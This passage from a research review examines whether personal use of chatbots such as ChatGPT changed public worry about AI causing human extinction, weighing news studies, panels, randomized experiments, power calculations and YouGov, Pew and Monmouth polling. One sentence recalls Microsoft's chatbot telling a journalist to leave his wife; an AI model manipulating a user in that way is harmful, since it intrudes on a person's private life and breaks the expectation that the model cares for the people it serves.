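Baumann and colleagues suspect that media coverage played a large part in the change in Switzerland, where the share of news articles mentioning AI tripled. Isaksen and colleagues say they can't rule out an effect of media coverage, because they didn't measure what their participants had read. News could produce a gap in worry between users and non-users if the same articles led people both to try chatbots and to worry about AI.

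The Dutch study tested half of this idea directly. Dubèl and colleagues collected 2,056 articles about ChatGPT from January to October 2023 and used software to rate how positive or negative they were. They also estimated how much of this coverage each respondent had seen. For each newspaper or site, they multiplied the number of days a week the person read it by the number of articles it had published in the four weeks before the interview.

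News coverage made people aware of ChatGPT. Among people who hadn't heard of it, the researchers' model predicts that 54% of those with high exposure to the coverage would learn about it by the next interview, compared with 45% of those with low exposure. But people who saw more negative coverage did not become noticeably more negative about ChatGPT's effect on society than their earlier answers predicted. Overall, the coverage didn't become more negative during the year either.

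In the Netherlands, news coverage probably encouraged use, since people had to hear of ChatGPT before they could try it, but the researchers did not detect an effect on opinion. On this evidence, ordinary news about ChatGPT is unlikely to explain a large gap between users' and non-users' views of its effect on society.

The evidence has important gaps, though. The researchers estimated exposure from people's usual reading habits, so they didn't know which articles anyone had read. They also rated only sentences that mentioned ChatGPT, so an article that quoted scientists warning of extinction without naming it wouldn't have counted. On a scale from 1 (worse) to 7 (better), average views of ChatGPT's effect dipped from 3.6 to 3.3 in March and April, around the time of the open letter, and had recovered by the summer. Only people who had heard of ChatGPT answered the question, so some of the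 dip may have come from people who had only recently heard of it.

Warnings about catastrophe may well be more persuasive than everyday coverage. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), Hoes and Gilardi found that exposure to stories about existential risk raised concern about catastrophic risks without reducing concern about present harms. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that the average estimate of existential risk from AI among 89 people rose from 50.5% before a public event at Harvard University to 56.9% after it. These people were already far more worried than the public, and the study had no comparison group, but it suggests that argument alone can raise estimates of catastrophe within a few hours.

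The Dutch researchers could have tested personal use in the same way as news. At each interview they asked whether people had never heard of ChatGPT, had only heard of it, had tried it or used it regularly, but for their analysis they merged everyone who had at least heard of it into one group. If they separated the groups again, they could see whether people who had just tried ChatGPT changed their views more than people who had only heard of it, controlling for news exposure. The study therefore weakens the case that news caused people's general views of ChatGPT, but provides no evidence that personal use did.

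### A panel that loses the people who stay away

IWM's study of Americans should be able to catch people as they start using AI, because it questioned them six times, about two months apart. *Data Descriptor for HMC Data Set* (Henestrosa, 2025) reports that the share who used AI rose from 76% in the first wave to 89% in the last, but only about half of the original participants remained by then. The share could have risen this much with no new users if 40% of the users and 77% of the non-users had dropped out. The rise is probably due partly to people starting to use AI and partly to people leaving the study.

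A more serious problem is that the researchers excluded anyone who neither used AI nor was open to using it soon, even from the sixth questionnaire. Someone who tried ChatGPT in October, found it frightening and decided never to use it again would therefore have been dropped from the study, and her fear would not have been recorded. People who never intend to use AI would make the best comparison group, but they were excluded from the start. The study also counted Siri and Alexa as AI, so some of its users may never have used a chatbot like ChatGPT.

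The questionnaire asks how concerned people are when they think about AI, and whether they agree with the statement "I am afraid of AI", but neither item mentions catastrophe. In *Longitudinal Dataset of Psychological Variables Influencing AI Perception and Usage*, Faller, Henestrosa and colleagues describe the analysis as still in progress and do not report whether starting to use AI changed people's concern. The anonymised answers are public, so other researchers could check.

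*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) reports on a much smaller panel of 114 people, followed for more than a year. They came to rate themselves as more dependent on AI, while their positive and negative attitudes towards it both weakened. This roughly fits the third reading, in which people get used to chatbots without being won over or frightened. But without figures for people who don't use AI, we can't tell whether use caused these changes.

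A pollster could collect the missing evidence by asking current non-users how likely they think extinction is, then asking them again a year later. But it is too late to do this for people who started using chatbots in 2023, and few of today's non-users expect to start. In Pew's February 2026 survey, 5% of non-users thought they were very or extremely likely to use a chatbot within a year, and another 16% thought it somewhat likely. A panel of 1,000 non-users might therefore produce about 100 new users, so any estimated effect would have a margin of error of about 9 points.

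## Experiments that assigned people to use a chatbot

In July 2023, Haslberger and colleagues asked British adults whether "AI poses a serious threat to humanity". Some had just used ChatGPT for three office-style tasks, and the others had done the same tasks without it. Agreement was 48.8% in the group without ChatGPT and 10.2 percentage points lower in the group that used it.

This experiment randomly chose who used ChatGPT, so it is the best evidence so far that using a chatbot changes what people say about AI and humanity. It favours the second reading, that use reassures people, even though frequent users in YouGov's poll three months earlier were more worried than people who never used AI.

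### Three tasks and a question about humanity

In April and early May 2023, YouGov asked 34,211 people on its British panel whether they had ever used ChatGPT, and 82% had not. The researchers drew their 1,041 participants from the 5,350 who had their own account. Two-thirds of the participants were men, and about four-fifths had a degree.

The first task was to improve a harsh, badly spelled email about a dispute at work. In the second, participants judged how persuasive two texts of about 500 words were, one for and one against a universal basic income. In the third, they answered three questions about a difficult passage adapted from the entrance test for American law schools. Participants earned double YouGov's usual rate, and the top tenth of each group got a bonus. The typical participant finished the survey in 28 minutes. After the tasks, participants answered questions about job security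 and then responded to four statements about AI, including the one about a threat to humanity.

The standard error, which is the margin of error divided by 1.96, was 3.1 points, so the 95% interval for the effect is

−10.2 ± 1.96 × 3.1,

or about 4 to 16 points lower. If ChatGPT had no effect, a difference this large would turn up about once in 1,000 such experiments. The survey measured ten outcomes, which gave chance ten opportunities, but the probability of so extreme a result on at least one of them would still be only about 1 in 100.

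The other statements about AI showed the same pattern, while expectations of losing one's own job hardly changed.

| Statement | Agreed or thought it likely without ChatGPT | Difference with ChatGPT | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI poses a serious threat to humanity | 48.8% | −10.2 points | −16 to −4 |
| The government should limit some forms of AI | 66.6% | −8.3 points | −14 to −2 |
| People like me are likely to benefit from AI | 61.7% | +8.8 points | +3 to +14 |
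| AI products have more benefits than drawbacks | 48.9% | +7.5 points | +1 to +14 |
| AI or other software will replace my job | 19.1% | −2.7 points | −7 to +2 |
| I will lose my job for lack of technological skill | 9.2% | +0.2 points | −3 to +4 |

These results contradict the prediction that the researchers had registered, so it is hard to suspect them of designing the study to find reassurance.

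The fall was also similar in other analyses. It was 11.5 points after adjustment for age, sex, education and income, and 10.0 points without the 30% of participants who used ChatGPT every week. Men and women reacted almost identically. In the group without ChatGPT, people outside professional and managerial jobs were more worried than professionals and managers (57% agreed, compared with 43%). Using ChatGPT lowered agreement by 16 points among the former and 6 points among the latter, but the difference between the two effects could easily be chance.

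It is less clear why ChatGPT reassured people. The great majority of those who used it rated it useful. At the end of the survey, participants wrote what they thought mattered most in dealing with AI's effects on the labour market, and the researchers used software to sort the answers into themes. The ChatGPT group wrote slightly more than the other group about AI's limitations, slightly less about helping people who lose their jobs, and as much about ethics and safety. These answers fit the idea that people worry less once they have seen what a chatbot gets wrong, but the support is weak because the differences in emphasis were only about 1.4 percentage points.

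All these figures come from a July 2024 working paper. The study was due to appear in the *Journal of European Public Policy* in 2025. In the abstract for that version, Haslberger and colleagues emphasise support for social policy and do not mention the threat to humanity. *Does AI change what people expect from government?* (University of St.Gallen, 2025), a summary of the findings, still describes the ChatGPT group as more positive about AI and less inclined to want government restrictions.

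### What the comparison leaves open

Before answering, the control group spent the session on demanding work, knowing that ChatGPT could have helped but that they weren't allowed to use it. If this made AI seem more powerful or menacing, some of the 10-point difference comes from increased worry in the control group, not reduced worry in the group that used ChatGPT.

A third group that answered the questions without doing any tasks would have shown which group's views had changed. In a trial run, the researchers included a control group that heard nothing about AI beforehand. They dropped it because many of its members used ChatGPT anyway and their answers were generally of lower quality.

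The experiment also provides little evidence about how people react to using ChatGPT for the first time. To qualify for the study in the spring, participants had to say they had used ChatGPT. In July, 23% said they had an account but never used it, and most of them had probably tried it and lost interest. Anyone likely to be astonished or frightened by a first session had therefore probably already had one, and the experiment measured the effect of another. Haslberger and colleagues accept that any "wow" effect would be weaker in such a sample, so they regard their estimates as conservative. However, if new users tend to be alarmed instead of reassured, the effect on them could be in the opposite direction.

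Among people in the control group who did not use ChatGPT weekly, 51% saw a serious threat. Together with the figure for the whole group, this implies that about 43% of weekly users did. An 8-point difference between groups of this size could be due to chance, but it is not evidence that regular users in Britain were more afraid.

Some participants may have ignored their instructions. The study compares people whom the researchers encouraged to use ChatGPT with people whom they told not to, whatever each person then did. If some in the first group worked unaided, or some in the second cheated, the difference understates the effect of actually using it. The correction is

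effect of use = difference in worry ÷ difference in the share who used ChatGPT.

For example, if 90% of the first group and 5% of the second had used it, the effect would be 10.2 ÷ 0.85, or 12 points.

At least 37 members of the ChatGPT group, or 7%, apparently had ChatGPT write their answer to the final question about the labour market, compared with one person in the control group. They could also have consulted it about the threat to humanity. Even if all 37 did, and it persuaded every one of them not to agree, this would account for less than 4 of the 10 points.

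A bigger problem is that people answered the question about humanity minutes after ChatGPT had helped them with paid work, when they may have felt positive about anything to do with AI. Nobody asked them again later, so we don't know how long the effect lasted.

The answers may reflect more than considered opinion. On a scale from 0 (extremely left-wing) to 10 (extremely right-wing), the ChatGPT group placed itself a third of a point further left than the control group, though editing an email with a chatbot is unlikely to change anyone's politics. The researchers suspect that people who had just supported government training schemes rated themselves as more left-wing to be consistent.

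Or the ChatGPT group may have contained more left-wing people from the start, which can't be ruled out because nobody asked participants about their politics beforehand. That imbalance probably wouldn't explain the fall in worry, though. In the British survey of December 2025, people further to the left were slightly more worried about chatbots, so having more of them in the ChatGPT group should have raised its level of worry.

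The question's wording limits what the result shows about fear of catastrophe. A "serious threat to humanity" need not mean extinction, and people who had just answered two questions about job security might have been thinking of unemployment. Worries about unemployment probably don't fully explain the result, because using ChatGPT hardly changed people's fears for their own jobs and increased their support for government retraining, which they would be unlikely to want if they expected no disruption. But they could still have been thinking of misinformation or dependence on machines. The paper also counts only those who agreed, so some of the 10-point change may come from people who moved to the middle of the five-point scale without rejecting the idea that AI threatens humanity.

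### Conversations instead of office work

Schmidt and colleagues ran an experiment in April 2023, when many people still had little or no experience of chatbots. They had some of their 220 participants chat briefly with a chatbot based on GPT-3.5, the model then behind the free version of ChatGPT, and compared them with participants who didn't.

The conversation made people less afraid of that chatbot. They enjoyed it more but became more critical and realistic about its abilities. Some of the reassurance carried over to familiar, concrete uses of AI such as medicine, but not to more abstract or speculative matters. People's hopes for what AI could do for society stayed the same.

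Human extinction is a highly speculative subject, so this experiment supports the third reading, that chatbots make little difference to worry about catastrophe. At least two explanations could reconcile its results with those from July 2023. Useful work may reassure people more than chatting does, or this experiment may have been too small to detect a fall in worry.

In *P(doom) versus AI optimism*, Princeton psychologists Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano came closer to asking about catastrophe. They studied how a brief conversation with a chatbot affected Americans' views of AI. Hedrih (2026) reports in *Most Americans don’t fear an AI apocalypse, according to new research* that 402 people from the research website Prolific took part in June 2023. Half went straight to the survey, and the rest first spent at least 10 minutes with ChatGPT or with Replika or Anima, two chatbots that people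 use for companionship. The survey included the statement "I worry that AI will take over the world", and most participants disagreed with it.

The abstract doesn't report how the conversation affected people's answers. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis*, a summary by a company that sells AI services, reports that it made no significant difference to overall attitudes, except that people who had talked to a chatbot were less interested in talking to another. The same summary gives an average of 3.40 out of 7 on the scale of worry about AI doom, where 4 is neutral. A company's marketing page is a weak source for a scientific result, and answers to a single item, such as the one about AI taking over the world, may have changed even if overall attitudes didn't.

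Averaging across different chatbots could also hide the effect of any one of them. If a third of the chatbot group had used ChatGPT and it had lowered their worry by 12 points, while the two companion chatbots had no effect, the group's average would have fallen by only 4 points.

Longer sessions changed attitudes in a laboratory study, *Use matters* (Flaßhoff, Anicker and Marcinkowski, 2025), which gave participants three 20-minute sessions with ChatGPT. Using it made people more accepting of AI, especially when the researchers guided them in exploring what it could do instead of having them use it for a practical purpose. This exploration also encouraged "solutionism" (the belief that technology can solve all major problems), including uncritical beliefs about what AI will be able to do.

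Bengio became worried when ChatGPT raised his expectations of AI. The laboratory participants also seem to have ended up expecting more of AI, but they became more accepting of it. Most people don't already know the arguments for why powerful AI might be uncontrollable, so learning that it is powerful may sound like good news to them. However, people can become more accepting of AI and still fear that it will cause a catastrophe.

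### Effects that small studies miss

When a study finds no significant change, the true effect may be zero or the study may have been too small to detect it. A common standard is that an experiment should have an 80% chance of detecting an effect, which statisticians call 80% power. With *n* people in each of two groups, the smallest effect that meets this standard is approximately

(1.96 + 0.84) × √(2/*n*)

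standard deviations. The standard deviation measures how widely people's answers are spread. The 1.96 is the usual threshold for a significant result, and the 0.84 raises the chance of passing it from 50% to 80%.

If Schmidt and colleagues had 110 people in each group, the smallest effect they could reliably detect was 2.8 × √(2/110), or about 0.38 standard deviations. On a question where about half the respondents agree, the standard deviation is about 50 percentage points, so that effect is about 19 points. They could reliably have detected a drop in agreement from 50% to 31%, but few people would expect a short chat to have an effect that large.

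The fall in the British experiment was about 0.2 standard deviations, which is equivalent to 10 points on an agree-or-disagree question. A study using such a question with 110 people per group would have had only about a one-in-three chance of finding a significant effect of that size. A finer answer scale would improve the odds somewhat. With about 200 people per group, as in the Princeton experiment, the chance is about one in two, and the smallest reliably detectable effect is 0.28 standard deviations, or 14 points.

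Both null results are therefore compatible with the British finding and equally compatible with a rise in worry of several points. If a study with 110 people per group had found no difference, its 95% interval would have run from 13 points lower to 13 points higher.

The April 2023 study found different results for concrete and speculative uses, but this doesn't prove that chatbots affect people's views of only the concrete ones. A real effect on both could have been large enough to be statistically significant for medicine and slightly too small for the rest. To show that the effects differed, the researchers would have to test the difference between them directly, which requires even more people than detecting either effect.

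Experiments need many more people to detect smaller changes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point change, an experiment needs about 390 people in each group. For a 5-point change it needs about 1,570, because halving the effect quadruples the number needed. Haslberger and colleagues had enough people to detect an effect of 9 points or more. If their result had been a fall of 4 points, the smallest fall in their interval, they would most likely have reported no significant effect on the threat item.

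### From one session to months of use

Two longer experiments leave the question largely open. In *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* (2026), researchers at Singapore Management University asked 52 participants to talk to ChatGPT as a friend for at least five minutes a night for five days. ChatGPT then ran on GPT-4o, a newer model than those of 2023. The participants also kept a journal for five days, and the order of the two activities was random. They saw technology as more empathetic and more alive after the chats than after the journal, but their general attitudes to AI did not differ.

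The design would have understated a lasting effect. Participants answered one survey at the end of each week and none before they began. The 27 people who chatted first had already used ChatGPT when they answered the journal survey, so if the chats had permanently changed their views, the change would appear in both surveys and the difference between them would be zero. Only the 25 who wrote the journal first would show a difference, so the average effect would look about half its true size. A short-lived effect would show up in full, so the experiment was better at detecting temporary changes than lasting ones.

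*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (Guingrich and Graziano, 2025) randomly assigned 183 people either to talk to Replika or to play word games such as Wordle for 10 minutes a day over three weeks. Participants sent in screenshots as proof. They did their assigned activity on an average of 6.6 days a week, and 155 of them finished the study. Long trials are therefore feasible if researchers pay participants well (in this case, $110 for full participation, before bonuses).

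The study tested hypotheses about loneliness and relationships and found no overall effect on either. But in every survey, including one before the first chat, participants also answered questions about AI's good and bad effects on society. The data are public, so other researchers could test whether three weeks with a companion chatbot changed those views. They could use the answers from before the first chat to remove much of the variation that has nothing to do with the chatbot.

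The table shows how much time participants spent with a chatbot in five of the experiments and the smallest effect each could reliably detect from a single survey. The estimate for the Singapore study assumes a moderate correlation (0.5) between each person's two sets of answers.

| Experiment | People compared | Time with the chatbot | Smallest reliably detectable effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Haslberger and colleagues | 504 and 537 | Part of a 28-minute survey | 0.17 standard deviations |
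| Schmidt and colleagues | About 110 and 110 | One short conversation | 0.38 |
| *P(doom) versus AI optimism* | About 200 and 200 | At least 10 minutes | 0.28 |
| *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* | 52, in both conditions | About 25 minutes over five days | 0.39 |
| Guingrich and Graziano | 78 and 77 | About 3 hours over three weeks | 0.45 |

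Someone who uses a chatbot for 10 minutes a day spends about 60 hours a year with it. Even the longest of these trials involved only about three hours of use, and that trial had the least statistical power to detect an effect.

Multiplying a short session's effect by the number of sessions doesn't give the effect of longer use. If every half-hour with ChatGPT lowered worry by 10 points, a week of use would eliminate it. The reassurance may come entirely from the first few sessions, or it may wear off between sessions. Months of use might also have effects that a single session can't, such as making people depend on the chatbot or letting them watch it improve.

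In a trial lasting months, researchers also couldn't keep the control group from using chatbots. Suppose they give one group free subscriptions, and after six months 70% of that group uses a chatbot regularly, compared with 50% of the control group. If regular use lowers worry by 10 points, average worry would differ between the groups by only 0.20 × 10, or 2 points. Detecting that difference would take nearly 10,000 people in each group.

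Researchers could instead pay regular users to stop for a month. The groups would then differ more in how much they used chatbots, so the study would need fewer participants. But it would answer a slightly different question, because giving up a chatbot doesn't erase what someone has learned from it. Someone frightened by ChatGPT in 2023 would presumably stay frightened during a month without it.

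### Alarming conversations and newer models

The tasks in these experiments were mostly pleasant or dull, and a short session is unlikely to produce anything disturbing. If one conversation in 200 were alarming enough to make a person fear catastrophe, then having 504 people hold one conversation each would alarm two or three of them. That would raise worry in the group by half a percentage point, which no experiment of this size could detect. But someone who had 300 conversations in a year would have a 78% chance of at least one alarming conversation. Short experiments could therefore find that chatbots reassure people even if long use frightened most of them.

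A chatbot's abilities can unsettle people even if it says nothing sinister. In the interviews for *Effects of Large Language Model–Based Offerings on the Well-Being of Students*, some ChatGPT users despaired because it was so capable. One said that "we are not a match for AI", and another wondered whether this was the end for humanity. These are comments from a few people in a study with no control group, and some interviewees attributed their despair more to lost skills and obsolete jobs than to any loss of control. Still, this kind of fear could grow as students hand over more of their work, and a half-hour session would probably miss it.

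The 10-point fall in the British experiment is also a net figure, so ChatGPT could have frightened some people. Each person answered only once, so the data can't show how many.

None of the experiments described here used the far more capable models of 2026, or an AI agent that carries out a long job by itself. According to the University of St.Gallen summary, the British results are specific to mid-2023, and people may come to see more risk to their own jobs as AI becomes more powerful. If the participants in 2023 were reassured because ChatGPT's limitations were easy to see, a newer model should reassure people less. But people in 2026 have heard far more about what AI can do, so a strong performance may surprise them less than it would have in 2023. Repeating the three British tasks with a current model, and including people who have never used a chatbot, would test both possibilities.

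## Checking how much use could have moved public opinion

If a chatbot frightened half of the people who tried it, but only one person in a hundred had tried it, worry in the whole country would rise by half a percentage point, which no ordinary poll could detect. So even a large effect on users may explain very little of a change in public opinion, depending on how many people had started using chatbots before opinion changed.

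Very few American adults had used ChatGPT at first. YouGov's *Daily Survey* (2023) found that 47% had heard at least a little about it in the last week of January. Only 12% of those, or about 6% of all adults, had used it to generate text. Pew Research Center's *A majority of Americans have heard of ChatGPT* (2023) found that 14% had tried it by mid-March, and by July the share was 18%.

### From users to the whole country

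The national effect of use is a simple product:

change in national worry = share of adults who became users × average effect on them.

If chatbot use caused the whole 26-point raw gap in YouGov's second April 2023 poll, it would have raised national worry by about 5 points (0.18 × 26), since 18% of adults had tried ChatGPT. That is a high estimate, because the gap compares frequent users with people who never used AI, while the 18% includes people who tried ChatGPT only once. If use instead lowered worry by 10 points, as in the British experiment, national worry would have fallen by about 2 points.

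| Assumed effect on each new user | National change by July 2023 (18% had used ChatGPT) | National change by February 2026 (44% used it) |
|---|---|---|
| +26 points (the whole raw gap) | +5 points | +11 points |
| +15 points (roughly what may remain after adjusting for age, education, sex and party) | +3 points | +7 points |
| −10 points (the British experiment) | −2 points | −4 points |

YouGov's own figures allow a higher estimate. In April 2023, 46% of Americans were concerned about extinction, compared with 37% of those who never used AI tools. If use caused the entire difference, it added 9 points, and 37% of Americans would have been concerned even if nobody had ever used AI. But the 9 points cover every kind of AI tool. In January, 23% of Americans told YouGov that they used AI tools very or somewhat often, about four times the share who had used ChatGPT. So at least 17 of those 23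 points were people who had never generated text with ChatGPT. Many of them had presumably been using other tools for years, and use of those older tools can't explain a change that came after ChatGPT.

Pew's measure of general concern rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023. In TechNewsWorld's *Pew Finds More Americans Worried About AI Than Excited by It* (2023), Alec Tyson, an associate director of research at Pew, called this a notable shift for eight months. Five points would be about a third of that 14-point rise, but the comparison mixes two outcomes because the 26-point gap is about extinction and Pew asked about AI in daily life.

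An upper limit calculated from Pew's figures alone avoids the problem. To produce a 14-point rise, using ChatGPT would have had to make an extra 78 in every 100 users concerned (14 ÷ 0.18). But if 38% of the people who became users were already concerned in December, only the other 62% could become concerned, which would have raised the national figure by 11 points at most. If the starting figure was 30%, because users were young, the maximum is 13 points. People's own use of ChatGPT therefore can't have produced the whole rise, and it's hard to believe that it produced even half.

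According to Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026), general concern about AI rose by 13 points among adults under 30 between 2022 and 2023, and by 16 points among those 65 and over. A third of the younger group had used ChatGPT by the summer of 2023. Pew's other figures imply that only about one in 20 of the older group had, so nearly all of the rise among older people must have come from something else.

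### How users could worry people who had never used a chatbot

The formula leaves out people who became worried because of someone else's chatbot use. A user might tell her family that a chatbot had just done her job, and she might be more persuasive than any newspaper.

These indirect effects could be large. If direct use added 5 points to Pew's figure, the remaining 9 points would have to come from people who hadn't used ChatGPT. That would be one newly concerned non-user for every two users, which isn't absurd, since one user can talk to many people.

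Seeing what a chatbot wrote for someone else was also far more common than using one. In January 2023, 38% of Americans who had heard of ChatGPT told YouGov that they had seen text it generated for another person but hadn't used it themselves. That is about 18% of all adults, or about three people for every one who had used it. YouGov didn't ask whether they found the text alarming.

A single conversation can also reach people through the press, as when Microsoft's chatbot told a journalist to leave his wife. Similarly, if ChatGPT alarms an expert such as Bengio, his warnings can worry people who have never used it.

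In all of these cases a chatbot's behaviour contributed to the worry, but the worried person heard about it secondhand, so the cases aren't evidence that people were frightened by their own use. Secondhand stories can also hide an effect of use from researchers who compare users with non-users. If using a chatbot raised users' worry by 10 points and their stories raised everyone else's by 6, a panel study would find an effect of only 4. Stories can reassure people too. A man who hears from his daughter that ChatGPT can't do simple sums may stop worrying about it.

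News coverage reaches nearly everyone, so it could have moved public opinion with a much smaller average effect per person than chatbot use would need. By August 2023, 89% of Americans had heard at least a little about AI, according to Pew Research Center. An average effect of 16 points on those people would produce the 14-point rise, whereas the average effect on ChatGPT users would have to be 78 points. Two of the commentators who spoke to TechNewsWorld blamed the press. Rob Enderle, a technology analyst, said that articles about risks attract more readers than articles about benefits. Daniel Castro of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, said that Americans mostly see negative headlines about AI.

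Neither had evidence that the headlines changed anyone's mind, and the Dutch study that looked for such an effect on views of ChatGPT didn't detect one. Castro also suggested another explanation, that people now mean something else by "AI". Someone who thought of film recommendations in 2022 and a chatbot in 2023 could give Pew a more worried answer without changing her view of either.

### Worry about human survival before and after ChatGPT

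A better test would be a poll that asked about human survival both before and after ChatGPT's release. Few polls could serve as this test. Our World in Data, which publishes long-run statistics, notes that most surveys about AI measure opinion at only one point in time.

The best American comparison comes from Monmouth University, which asked its question about AI's threat to the human race in 2015 and again in January 2023.

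| Answer | March–April 2015 | January 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Very worried | 16% | 25% |
| Somewhat worried | 28% | 30% |
| Not too worried | 28% | 28% |
| Not at all worried | 27% | 16% |

The total share who were worried rose from 44% to 55%. The margin of error on the 11-point difference is about 7 points, so the rise was probably real but may have been small. It was also specific to worry about human survival, since the share who expected AI to do more harm than good barely changed, from 42% in 2015 to 41% in 2023.

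Sixty per cent of Monmouth University's respondents in 2023 had heard of products such as ChatGPT. Monmouth didn't ask whether they had used one, but YouGov's survey that week suggests that about 6% of adults had. Even if using ChatGPT had worried every user who wasn't already worried, the national figure would have risen by only about 3 points. If it had raised the share of users who were worried by 26 points, the national figure would have risen by less than 2. Most of the rise Monmouth found must therefore have been caused by something other than chatbot use.

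It may also have happened long before ChatGPT, since nearly eight years passed between the polls. In a 2019 poll by Scott Rasmussen, reported by the Spokane television station KREM, 57% of registered voters saw AI as a threat to the human race. That poll used different wording, and seeing a threat isn't the same as worrying about it, but such views were already common before anyone had used ChatGPT.

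Some of the rise may come from changes to the questionnaire. In 2023, Monmouth asked about ChatGPT, news articles written by AI, students cheating, and a federal agency to regulate AI before it asked about human survival. None of those questions was in the 2015 poll. People who have just considered whether AI needs a regulator like the one for medicines may be more likely to call it dangerous.

Between the two polls, worry rose by about 4 points among adults under 35 (from 42% to 46%) and by 12 points in both older groups. If chatbot use were driving the change, one would expect a larger rise among younger people, who had heard far more about AI by 2023 and were more likely to have tried ChatGPT. However, the samples in each age group are small, and the difference between 4 and 12 points could be chance.

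Greater awareness doesn't explain the rise in any simple way either. The share of people who had heard a lot about recent developments in AI rose from 12% to 35%. But in both years, these people were about as worried as those who had heard little or nothing, so a shift from one group to the other would barely change the overall level of worry.

Monmouth University's 2015 figures also show that putting a raw gap into the formula can mislead. In that poll, 36% of people who relied on technology a great deal were worried about human survival, compared with 56% of those who didn't rely on it at all. By 2023, heavy reliance had grown from 37% of the public to 47%. If the gap had been causal and nothing else had changed, worry would have fallen by one or two points, but it rose by 11.

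British polls allow a comparison over a much shorter interval. Since 2016, YouGov has asked Britons to choose up to three likely causes of human extinction (YouGov, 2023). The share choosing robots or AI was 5% in 2016, 7% in February 2022 and 17% in about June 2023. Most of the increase therefore came between the last two dates, a period that included ChatGPT's release.

By the same formula, the direct explanation is unlikely here too. About 18% of Britons YouGov surveyed that spring had ever used ChatGPT. For use alone to add 10 points, more than half of them would have had to start naming AI because of it. YouGov instead pointed to newspaper headlines about the Center for AI Safety's statement, which had appeared only days earlier. The share of Britons who thought extinction likely in their own lifetime hadn't risen, so people seem to have changed their minds more about what might cause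 extinction than about whether it would happen soon.

British attitudes had also begun to change before ChatGPT. YouGov found that the share of Britons who wanted the government to have contingency plans for threats from robots and AI rose from 27% in 2016 to 43% in early 2022, and then to 64% in 2023. A researcher who compared only 2016 with 2023 might credit chatbots with the whole 37-point rise, even though 16 points of it came before ChatGPT.

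### Worry dipped and recovered while use kept growing

There is more evidence for the period after 2023, because YouGov repeated its extinction question several times while Pew tracked ChatGPT use. The most recent results for that question come from a survey that ended on 2 April (YouGov, 2026).

| Year | Extinction concern (YouGov) | ChatGPT use (Pew) | Use of AI tools at least weekly (YouGov) | General concern (Pew) |
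|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 46% in April, 43% in November | 18% | 20% in June | 52% |
| 2024 | 39% in March, 36% in December | 23% | – | 51% |
| 2025 | 37% in March, 43% in June | 34% | 28% in March, 32% in June | 50% |
| 2026 | 45% in April | 44% | 37% in April | 52% |

Use rose every year, although Pew's change of wording makes the last increase uncertain. Extinction concern fell by 10 points between April 2023 and December 2024, then rose by almost as much. The fall is too large to be chance. Concern also fell and recovered among those who gave an opinion, from 53% in April 2023 to 43% in March 2025 and 54% in April 2026, so the fall isn't explained by more people being unsure.

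If using ChatGPT changed every new user's worry by the same amount, national concern should have moved in one direction as use grew. Instead it fell and then rose, and both changes were too big for new users alone to explain. Between April 2023 and March 2025, concern fell by 9 points while the share of people who had used ChatGPT grew by about 16. To account for that drop, ChatGPT would have had to lower new users' worry by about 56 points. Over the next year, concern rose by 8 points and use by about 10, so ChatGPT would have had to raise new users' worry by about 80 points.

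The spring of 2025 is a good test because YouGov measured both things in the same two surveys. Between March and June, extinction concern rose by 6 points and weekly use of AI tools by 4. Even if all the additional weekly users who weren't already concerned had become so, they would have added only two or three points. (The 6-point rise is itself only slightly larger than its margin of error.)

General concern, by contrast, was 52% in both August 2023 and June 2026 (Pew Research Center, 2026), although another quarter of the population had started using ChatGPT in between. This is only weak evidence for the third reading, that use makes little difference, because an effect of 10 points in either direction among these new users would have changed the national figure by less than 3 points. The flat total also combines a steep rise among young adults with a fall among people aged 50 to 64.

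### Why the two trends can't settle the matter

Any effect of chatbot use could fit the change in national worry, because other events in those years also affected worry by an unknown amount. Suppose using ChatGPT made people 10 points more worried. New users would then have added nearly 2 points to national worry between April 2023 and March 2025, so other causes must have lowered it by nearly 11. If using ChatGPT made people 10 points less worried, other causes lowered national worry by only 7. Both are believable. For example, the open letters of 2023 had dropped out of the news by then, and nobody knows how much that reduced worry.

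The effect of use may also have changed, since newer chatbots may be less reassuring than those of 2023. They could even have alarmed long-time users, whom the formula leaves out because it counts only new users. If newer models raised worry by an average of 18 points among the 44% of Americans who used ChatGPT in 2026, that alone would produce the 8-point recovery. Such an effect is large but not impossible, so the recovery doesn't rule out the first reading, that use raised worry.

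The conclusion can also depend on which survey series is used. The headline finding of the Quinnipiac University Poll of March 2026 was that Americans' use of AI was increasing while their views of it soured. Someone who saw only that poll might conclude that using AI makes people view it more negatively, while someone who saw only YouGov's extinction figures up to the end of 2024 might conclude that it makes them less worried. Almost anything that grew steadily in those years, such as the price of a cinema ticket, would show the same relationships with worry.

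YouGov's results aren't perfectly comparable with one another either. The first came from a three-question poll in which people had just read the open letter's warnings. In April 2026 the question was the last of 30 that YouGov published from a survey about AI, after others about deepfakes, weapons, conscious machines and the use of deadly force. Both settings might have raised concern, but not necessarily equally.

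National figures can also stay steady while many individuals change their answers. Among the people who answered both of Annenberg's 2026 surveys, expectations for the country barely changed overall, but the correlation between their first and second answers was only 0.64, where 1 would mean a perfect match. Their reports of how often they used AI changed about as much, with a correlation of 0.66. Annenberg could therefore check whether the people who began using AI more were the ones whose views changed. YouGov could split the extinction-concern results from each survey it already has into users and non-users. If concern has recovered equally in both groups since 2024, people's own use of AI is unlikely to be the cause.
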